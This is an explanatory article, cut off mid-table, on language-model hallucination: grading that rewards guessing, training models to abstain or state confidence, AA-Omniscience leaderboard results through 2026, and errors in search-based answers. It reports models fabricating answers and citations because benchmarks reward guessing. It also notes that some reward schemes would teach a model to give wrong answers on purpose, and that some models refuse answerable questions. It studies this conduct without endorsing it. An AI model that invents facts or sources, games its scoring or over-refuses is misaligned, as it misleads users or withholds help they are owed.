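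*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues looked for stronger evidence, from experiments in which one specified change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability while the starting model, other training choices and test questions stayed the same. None of the 58 sources they reviewed contained such an experiment. They stress that this leaves the question open and doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

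The effect of reasoning at the time of answering is easier to isolate, because some models let users turn it on or off. One of the pairs Yao and colleagues compared was a single model, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on raised its accuracy from 61.1% to 65.1% on TriviaQA and from 5.8% to 6.7% on SimpleQA.

More recent models gained nothing from extra reasoning on *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks answers against a simulated world whose true state is known. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum reasoning setting, and from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about cause and effect.

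## Training and grading models to say "I don't know"

Most popular tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, as do the automatic checks used in reasoning training. Kalai and colleagues prove that "I don't know" is never the best reply under this grading, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right, however unsure the model is. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to keep the versions that guess.

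### How large a penalty makes declining worthwhile

Deducting points for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect:

expected score = *p* − *L* × (1 − *p*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if an error loses 1 point, more than 75% sure if it loses 3, and more than 90% sure if it loses 9. If a model is 60% sure and an error loses 3 points, answering would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, so it should decline. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for an error sets the same 75% threshold.

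Even a small penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, the older o4-mini was 2 percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting a twentieth of a point per error would put the newer model ahead. Deducting a full point would give both models negative scores, lower than the zero a program would get by declining every question.

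The older o4-mini's lead over GPT-5-mini didn't come from knowing more, either. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%.

### What the main leaderboards reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". Two of the nine, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are multiple-choice exams without a "don't know" option. In a third, SWE-bench, models try to fix software bugs, and a faulty fix gets the same score as an admission that the model couldn't find a fix.

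The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A fabricated answer can therefore still outscore an honest "I don't know".

The survey by Kalai and colleagues covers only ten benchmarks, and one of the leaderboards belongs to a project with hundreds of other tests, some of which list "I don't know" as the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few headline scores get most of the attention. The survey shows that the incentive to guess is widespread, but it can't show how much fabrication that incentive causes.

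### Telling the model how it will be graded

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. In February 2026 they tested whether this would make a method for reducing hallucinations look better or worse. In this method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they agree, the user sees the first answer; otherwise, the user sees "I don't know". They ran the test on four leading models, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

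They began with the plain questions. Their published scores imply these shares of right and wrong answers:

| Model | Right, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check prevented many wrong answers from every model, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

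The researchers then used rubrics to tell the models to answer only if their confidence was above 0, 50%, 75% or 90%. With the rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every threshold. This was partly because, at the zero threshold, where declining makes no sense, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed.

Stating the penalty also helped by itself. With one point deducted per error, GPT-5's average score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models generally declined more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough to keep their scores from falling below zero.

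Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't. Tests with an undisclosed penalty for errors are a better guide to its default behaviour. Kalai and colleagues cite one such measure, the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each error.

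### Rewarding abstention in training

The minimum error rate in Theorem 1 applies only to models that keep to the proportions of their training text, so later training can teach a model to decline. Changing pretraining itself would be riskier. Santosh Vempala, who co-authored the theorem, told IBM Think that penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction in pretraining might have undesirable side effects, because researchers don't fully understand why next-word prediction works as well as it does.

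Some earlier methods rewarded factual answers but assigned no separate value to abstaining. In 2023, Tian and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, marking the more factual answer in each pair as preferred. The reward grows as the model makes that answer more likely relative to the other. This reward does not specify how sure a model should be before it answers.

*TruthRL* (2025) sets that level directly:

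- right answer: +1
- "I don't know": 0
- wrong answer: −1

By the formula above, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. During training it produces a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group is either wrong or "I don't know", a right-or-wrong reward gives them all the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. The *TruthRL* reward scores "I don't know" above the wrong answers in such a group, but if the group includes a right answer, that answer scores highest.

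The researchers trained two models on one set of factual questions and tested them on four. These are the averages when the models answered from memory:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| – right-or-wrong reward | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| – *TruthRL* reward | 31% | 21% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 23% | 61% | 16% |
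| – right-or-wrong reward | 29% | 71% | 1% |
| – *TruthRL* reward | 19% | 13% | 69% |

The Llama model's hallucination rate fell from 78% to 30%, although the training added no knowledge. When the researchers supplied search results and trained five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each ended up answering 16–22% of the questions wrong, with no clear trend by size. The largest model still got the most questions right.

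The outcome depends heavily on the grader. When the researchers graded answers with a simple set of rules instead of a language model, the trained model declined to answer almost every question and, judging by its published scores, got essentially none right.

Another approach is to have the model always answer but state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward, where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

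reward = correct − (stated confidence − correct)²

A wrong answer scores −0.81 if given with 90% confidence and −0.01 if given with 10% confidence. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its expected reward is then that chance squared, so it still has a reason to give the answer most likely to be right.

Under some penalties for miscalibration, a model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that is 50% sure of its answer and reports that confidence honestly averages about −0.19 points, but it would earn zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

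Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that came with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 percentage points. Their alternative reward cut the gap to 3 points and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%. An application can then hide any answer whose stated confidence is too low.

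### Letting the user set the threshold

A medical service and a trivia game need different thresholds for answering, but the *TruthRL* reward fixes a single one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train one model that adapts to any threshold the user states. The version that put the threshold in the prompt failed because the model gave about as many wrong answers at high thresholds as at low ones.

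*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in the training algorithm. If the prompt asks for a share *t* of the model's answers to be right, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread.

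That division removes most of the information about the target. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know". A wrong answer loses 1 point at a 50% target and 9 points at a 90% target, but after the division, a wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores +1 in both cases. The model therefore learns the same thing from both targets. It can learn the difference only from groups that also contain a right answer, and these were rare.

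He and colleagues therefore dropped the division. Since the large penalties at high targets could then dominate training, they multiplied all the rewards by a factor that gradually shrank them as training went on, most strongly at high targets:

reward = (1 − *t*)^*b* × original reward, with *b* rising from 0 to 1

Multiplying every reward for a given target by the same positive number doesn't change when it pays to answer.

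When the target was raised from 10% to 90%, a trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model increased its abstention rate from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. This is better control, but the model still fell about nine points short of the 90% target.

Training the model itself to abstain may be unnecessary. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared trained abstention with a separate filter that withholds low-confidence answers. The comparison held answer rates equal, since a model can always reduce its errors by answering fewer questions.

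Of the questions that models trained with the *TruthRL* reward declined to answer, 84.3% were ones the original model had got wrong. The best filter tested on the original model sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings differed. It did equally well, at 84.6%. *TruthRL*'s remaining advantage came from answering more questions correctly, not from choosing more accurately which ones to decline.

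Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to be accurate and added a filter, a small program that predicts from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right. At equal answer rates, this combination's error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than *TruthRL*'s, though it was lower in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The results were close, but developers can change the filter's threshold at any time without retraining. A system can therefore use a model trained to guess without showing users its guesses.

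### Whether abstention carries over to new subjects

A model may learn to decline a certain kind of question instead of learning to recognise its own ignorance. *TruthRL* reports an example of each, using a Llama model that could originally solve 83% of a set of school maths problems. An older method, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it had repeatedly got wrong. After R-Tuning, the Llama model declined 91% of the maths problems. When the original model was instead trained on factual questions with the TruthRL method, it declined 3% of the maths problems and got 85% right.

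Training a model to abstain on maths problems may also help it abstain in other subjects. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trained a model this way and tested it on unanswerable questions from fields such as history, medicine and geography. Its score for abstaining at the right times ranged from 0.47 to 0.68 depending on the training setting, compared with 0.59 for a standard Qwen3 model. The paper calls this only a hint of generalisation.

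Confidence transfers less well to new kinds of questions. In Damani and colleagues' model, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points on the kind of question it had trained on, but averaged 21 points across six other question sets. That was still much smaller than the 46-point gap after right-or-wrong training. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a filter ranked answers better on a new set of questions, but its threshold, taken from another set, was so far off that showing the selected answers did more harm than good by the paper's scoring.

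He and colleagues' method worked least well on obscure facts. They measured how far the accuracy of a model's answers fell below each target and averaged the shortfall over targets from 0 to 90%. On competition maths, their 30-billion-parameter model had an average shortfall of zero, compared with 22 points after ordinary training. On SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the average shortfall was 36.8 points with their method and 37.2 with ordinary training.

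The model declined more SimpleQA questions, so it gave fewer wrong answers. But the shortfall implies only about 9% of its remaining answers were right. He and colleagues explain that errors on such questions usually come from missing knowledge, so the model has few right answers to pick out. A model that recognised this gap would have declined nearly every question at high targets, and theirs didn't. For the rare facts that the singleton bound concerns, this training reduced the number of guesses but didn't make the remaining ones reliable.

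*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that later fine-tuning can erode a model's learned tendency to say "I don't know", so a company that adapts a cautious model to its own needs may make it less cautious.

### How many right answers abstention costs

With the consistency check, GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. Compared with right-or-wrong training, the *TruthRL* reward led to 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones for the Llama model, and 10 fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones for the Qwen model. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained models that search for information. Making 20% of the training questions unanswerable reduced right answers by about 5 per hundred and wrong answers by about 24.

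Gemini 3 Pro had the worst trade-off, losing 10 right answers to prevent 19 wrong ones. So the trade-off is worthwhile in every one of these cases for anyone who considers a wrong answer at least as bad as a right answer is good.

These were mostly hard questions, though, and as questions get easier, a model that declines to answer loses more right answers for each error it avoids. Suppose a model would get 95 of 100 questions right but declines 10 of them. Even if those 10 include all 5 of its errors, it loses one right answer for each error it avoids.

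Training a model on more refusals doesn't necessarily make it refuse more often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, raising the share of refusals among the fine-tuning examples from 10% to 30% left the refusal rate at about 11% but lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 50.5%.

### Whether users would accept it

These experiments grade answers against a key, so they don't show whether people would keep using a chatbot that declined half their questions, as He and colleagues' smaller model did at the 90% target. Human raters dislike hedged answers, which suggests that many people wouldn't. Kate Soule, who directs product management for IBM's Granite models, said that current models put accuracy above everything else, but that a model that always says "I don't know" is "not very useful either", according to IBM Think.

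The acceptable rate of refusals also depends on the task. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't quantify the differences. Few users specify how confident a chatbot must be before it answers, so the developer's default threshold largely determines how often it guesses. A developer that sets a high threshold risks losing impatient users to a competitor whose chatbot always answers.

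## Factual questions without search: successive models from 2024 to 2026

Closed-book tests give the clearest record of how commercial models have changed. The newest models correctly answer many more obscure questions than their predecessors did, so they give fewer wrong answers overall. Hallucination rates, which measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, have not followed the same trend. The rate is about 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and about 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

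### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had a language-model agent write the questions from authoritative publications and revise or drop the ambiguous ones. For example, the agent narrowed a question about which case addressed "remoteness of damage" in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

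The researchers who built the test wanted questions only an expert in the field could answer. They also tried each question on models from several developers and used the results to keep the test hard.

The model has no documents or search engine. It is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A second model grades the reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the question counts as not attempted.

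Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate, the test has a combined measure, first called the Omniscience Index and now the net score. With *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* again standing for correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstained:

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

A right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% sure. A program that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original paper. The most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

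The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so accuracy and the net score are enough to calculate both the wrong-answer share and the hallucination rate. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 in April 2026, so it answered 37% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was the share of wrong answers among the 43% of questions it did not answer correctly, which is 37/43, or about 86%.

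### Results from November 2025 to September 2026

The table shows results for some of the leading models on the original 6,000 questions. Where Artificial Analysis gives only accuracy and the net score, the other two figures come from the same calculation, and those hallucination rates could be off by a few points because of rounding.

| Model | Date of results | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
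|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 54% | 88% | 41% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March–April 2026 | 55% | 49% | 22% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
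| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 65% or less | 60% or less | 21% or less | 44 |

At launch, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon joined them with a score of 13, mainly because it was far more accurate, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 54% and its hallucination rate as 88%. Jackson and colleagues listed a best score of 33 by April 2026 and a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra by September. The table omits Astra's exact accuracy, but it was no higher than 65%, the third-place figure.

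Most of this progress came from models knowing more, as the most accurate ones show. Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each led on accuracy at launch, in turn. From the first to the last, accuracy rose from 39% to 67% and wrong answers fell from 39 to 24 per hundred questions. Yet the hallucination rate went from 64% to 88%, then 86%, then 73%, so the later models were no better at declining to answer when they didn't know.

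Part of the rise may come from how the rate is calculated. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 300 wrongly and declines 300. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 300 of the 600 questions it didn't get right. If its successor learns the answers to 200 of the declined questions but otherwise stays the same, it will have 600 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 100 refusals, and its rate will be 75%, although it makes no new mistakes. A higher rate in a more knowledgeable model therefore doesn't prove that the model has become more prone to guessing.

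Although these results come from one series, small differences between dates mean little. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 54% in early reports and 56% in April 2026, presumably because the questions or the grading changed. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of its tests and noted that scores rose slightly as a result. Neither change could explain a 28-point gain in accuracy.

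The way Jackson and colleagues chose the questions may account for more of it. They used the failures of 2025 models to keep the test hard, so those models started at a disadvantage. A model with the same amount of knowledge but different gaps would tend to do better on questions the earlier models had got wrong.

The company also published 600 of the questions, a tenth of the test, and later models could have learned the answers. This can't explain much of the improvement, because a model that could answer half the questions without having seen them would have gained at most about five points by memorising the published answers. More recent training data also gave newer models little advantage, since fewer than 2% of the questions concerned information that first became available in 2025.

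### Knowledge and restraint change separately

Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 49% to 37%, entirely because the newer model knew much more. The share not answered correctly, which includes questions left unanswered, fell from 61% to 43%. When GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly, it was slightly more likely than GPT-5 to give a wrong answer rather than no answer.

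Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, gave roughly half as many false answers as Gemini 3 Pro, though its accuracy hardly changed. Jackson and colleagues put its accuracy at 55%, one point below Gemini 3 Pro's in the same results. Its net score of 33 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, compared with about 41% for Gemini 3 Pro at launch.

The experiments on rewarding abstention would predict this kind of change, although Google may have used other methods. The change is also strong evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's high hallucination rate wasn't an unavoidable result of its limited knowledge, because a model with almost the same accuracy could decline about half of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

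xAI's models also became more restrained. Grok 4 had a rate of 64% at launch, and in April 2026 a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate of any model on the leaderboard, at 17%. Unlike the two Gemini models, the two Grok models can't show whether the lower rate came at the expense of right answers, because Grok 4.20's accuracy fell outside the top three.

Models from the same period with the same accuracy can differ just as much in how often they answer wrongly. GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per hundred questions than Grok 4. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave less than half as many correct answers as either. It also answered far fewer questions wrongly (22%) because it often refused to answer, though it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

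Larger size raises accuracy more consistently than it lowers the hallucination rate, as the earlier experiments on models of different sizes suggested. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues report that the most accurate open-weight models were the larger ones, such as Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1. But Llama 3.1 405B beat the larger Kimi K2 models on the combined score, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Even a small model can have a low rate if it often declines to answer. G9v3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, had a rate of 12% in the September 2026 results.

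Developers also have a new reason to lower their models' hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, the composite score it uses to rank models. In the current version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

These weights discourage a good deal of guessing. For a model with an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 50%, answering one more question raises the index only if the model is more than about 67% sure of its answer. Nine of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", so the index changes what a headline score rewards. It is unknown whether this change caused any of the improvement, since developers rarely explain why they changed a model's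 behaviour.

### The October 2026 edition

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. GPT-5.6 Luna now grades the answers instead of the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash used at launch.

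Artificial Analysis warns that the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 200 wrongly and declines 200. If the testers then remove 200 easy questions that it got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% even though its answers haven't changed.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
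|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 questions | 60% | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| The 800 harder questions | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25 |

The model seems to have become less knowledgeable and more error-prone, although it is the same model giving the same answers. Its hallucination rate stays at 50% because that measure excludes questions the model answered correctly. New questions can still change the rate, so it can't safely be compared across editions.

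Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1 for this reason. But at its maximum effort setting, Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 on the old questions to 46 on the new ones, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 68%. Combining the two series would therefore show an improvement between September and October, even though the model hadn't changed.

Within the new edition, models can be compared directly:

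| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% or less | 53% or less | 18% or less | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 48% or less | 4% | 2–4% | 46 or less |

The limits for Argon follow from its place on the leaderboard. Its hallucination rate of 4% is the lowest of any model, but it isn't among the top three on the net score, where third place is 46. At that rate, an accuracy much above 48% would have put it in the top three.

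Gemini 4 Carbon, from the same generation as Argon, is the best evidence so far that a model can have broad knowledge and still avoid guessing. Per hundred questions, it gives about nine fewer right answers than Claude Fable 5.1, but about 17 fewer wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good. Excluding partial answers, about 7% of the answers Carbon gives are wrong, compared with 24% for Fable.

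Argon's extra caution is harder to justify. Compared with Carbon, it gets at least ten fewer questions right per hundred and at most about three fewer wrong. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right one does good. That might be true for a system that looks up drug doses or legal deadlines and passes anything it can't answer to a person or a search engine. For general questions, most people would probably find Carbon more useful.

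The scores can't show how Google brought Argon's rate so low. It may have used training that rewards abstention or a separate filter that withholds low-confidence answers. Zhang and colleagues found the two methods about equally good at choosing which answers to withhold. The difference may not matter much to users, but it matters for predictions about future models. If a filter is enough, a developer could lower a model's rate by adding one, even if the model still guesses as freely as Fable does.

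Artificial Analysis has also published part of the new question set. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991). Scores on the public questions averaged 0.2 points lower, so those questions were no easier at launch. If future models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, they have probably seen the answers in training.

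### The comparisons that developers choose

Developers also test their own models, and some of these tests have found that a newer model hallucinates more than an older one. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. This result is useful evidence because OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate it. GPT-5.5 also hallucinated more than an older OpenAI model on AA-Omniscience.

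Claims of improvement depend on which models the developer compares. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, wrong answers fell from 75% with o4-mini to 26% with gpt-5-thinking-mini, but that result wasn't typical of the GPT-5 models. The full GPT-5 got 49% right and 44% wrong when Kalai and colleagues tested it. That is a hallucination rate of about 86%, compared with 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The larger model answered more than twice as many questions correctly, but it also gave far more wrong answers. A customer who had read about the smaller model would have expected the larger one to be much more cautious.

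The same tests by Kalai and colleagues allow a check on AA-Omniscience, because three of the four models they ran also appear in the results for November 2025:

| Model | Hallucination rate on SimpleQA | Hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 97% | 88% |
| Grok 4 | about 92% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | about 86% | 81% |

All three models have high rates on both tests, so their tendency to guess isn't limited to one set of questions. Their rates are lower on AA-Omniscience, where the prompt asks them to answer only if confident, than on SimpleQA, where it doesn't. The questions also differ, so the instruction may explain only part of the gap. Grok 4's much larger drop moves it from second place in the table to last and suggests that some models respond to the instruction more than others.

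Google DeepMind (2025) announced that the error rate on FACTS Parametric, its test of knowledge from memory, was 35% lower for Gemini 3 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A relative reduction does not give the starting rate, so this could mean a fall from 60% to 39% or from 20% to 13%. A user would notice the first much more than the second.

A lower error rate can come from more knowledge or more restraint, and here it probably came from more knowledge. In their launch announcement, Jackson and colleagues put the hallucination rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro at more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which implies roughly 80% or more. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88%. Google's claim of fewer errors is therefore compatible with the finding that its new model still guessed nearly every time.

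### What hard questions say about ordinary use

Headlines about these rates are easy to misread. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported that the model had a hallucination rate of 91% on AA-Omniscience. The rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, so it doesn't mean that 91% of its answers are false. If a model answered 95% of everyday questions correctly and, as on the benchmark, gave wrong answers to 91% of the rest, it would be wrong on about 4.6% of all questions.

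That calculation assumes that a rate measured on expert questions also holds for easy ones, which nobody has established. A model may recognise that it doesn't know an obscure legal ruling yet confidently misremember the plot of a well-known film, or the reverse. Grok 4's differing results on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience show how much the rate can depend on the questions and the prompt.

The prompt is a particular concern for the models with the lowest rates. Few people tell a chatbot to answer only if it is confident. Kalai and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini the opposite, that only correct answers would earn credit, almost eliminated its refusals. Argon's 4% shows that the model can hold back when asked to, but doesn't measure what it does when a user simply asks a question.

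Averages across 42 topics also hide differences between subjects. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall and in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

Random variation is a smaller worry. Artificial Analysis runs each model through the questions only once, but Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models and got nearly the same scores each time. Reasoning effort makes more difference. The leaderboard often lists one model several times at different effort levels, and most of the leading scores come from the highest levels, which cost more and which many users don't choose.

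The test also covers only short, exact answers. It doesn't measure how many false details a model adds to a long biography, or errors in summaries (which Vectara tests) or in long conversations with web search (which the HalluHard benchmark covers). Many chatbots can now look up facts, so a closed-book rate overstates the problem for users whose chatbot does so. The rate is still relevant to those users because a model may not search when it is confident in a wrong answer.

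Rising accuracy on AA-Omniscience is not evidence against the singleton bound, which concerns only facts that the training text leaves out. Jackson and colleagues took their questions from publications, so each answer exists in writing and a large enough model could in principle learn it from its training text.

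## Answers based on documents and web search

Web search removes most errors on short factual questions. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for a reasoning version of GPT-5 with web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

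Longer answers are much harder to get right. When Fan and colleagues asked for detailed answers with citations, even the best search-equipped model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks for relevant text before the model answers. It turns the user's question into a search query and opens some of the pages or documents it finds. Many systems then cut the text into passages and keep those closest in meaning to the question. The model writes its answer with the selected passages in its prompt. The passages make a correct answer more likely, but the model can still make claims that aren't in them.

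Many chatbots search only when the model starts a search, and it may not do so if it already seems to have the answer. Fan and colleagues gave several models 350 short questions, including some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but obscure ones. The models tended to decline the questions about invented items and guess at those about obscure ones. (In the earlier programming tests, by contrast, most models treated invented packages as real.) Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure item to prompt a guess. If so, models may be most likely to guess on the questions where a search would help most.

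A search can also miss the page that has the answer. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* gives the example of a question with a wrong name in it, which makes a correct answer unlikely. The system may also find a document on the right subject that lacks the needed fact, or one in a language the model handles poorly.

Sometimes the pages themselves are wrong or contradict each other. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4.1, got almost nothing right. The researchers chose the questions for their difficulty, so the result shows that search can fail badly but not how often it does.

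A model that finds the right page can still misread it or add details from memory. The answer may then cite a real source for a claim that the source doesn't make. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the test requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who followed the link would find a genuine paper on the right subject and would have to read it to discover the error.

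### How HalluHard checks an answer

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The legal questions come mostly from an existing set and past bar exams. Half of the research questions concern papers with more than 1,000 citations, and the other half papers with 5 to 30. In each conversation, a second language model read the exchange so far and wrote two follow-up questions, so the tested model gave three answers. The researchers told the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

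For law, research and medicine, an automatic checker extracted claims and their citations from the answers. It searched for each source, opened the full text where it could, including PDFs, and checked whether the source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each field and checked up to five claims per answer.

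They ran all 200 coding conversations but judged each answer as a whole. An answer failed if it told the user to install or import something that doesn't exist, or used an invented function or option. The coding rate is the share of answers with at least one such error, while the rates in the other fields are shares of claims. The overall average gives the four fields equal weight, even though it combines two different measures.

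The rates also differ from those on closed-book tests. A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, and admissions of uncertainty don't count as claims. But Fan and colleagues treat retrieval errors separately, so they don't count a false statement as a hallucination if the model repeats it accurately from a web page.

### What search fixed and what it left

Fan and colleagues could compare only two models with and without search:

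| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
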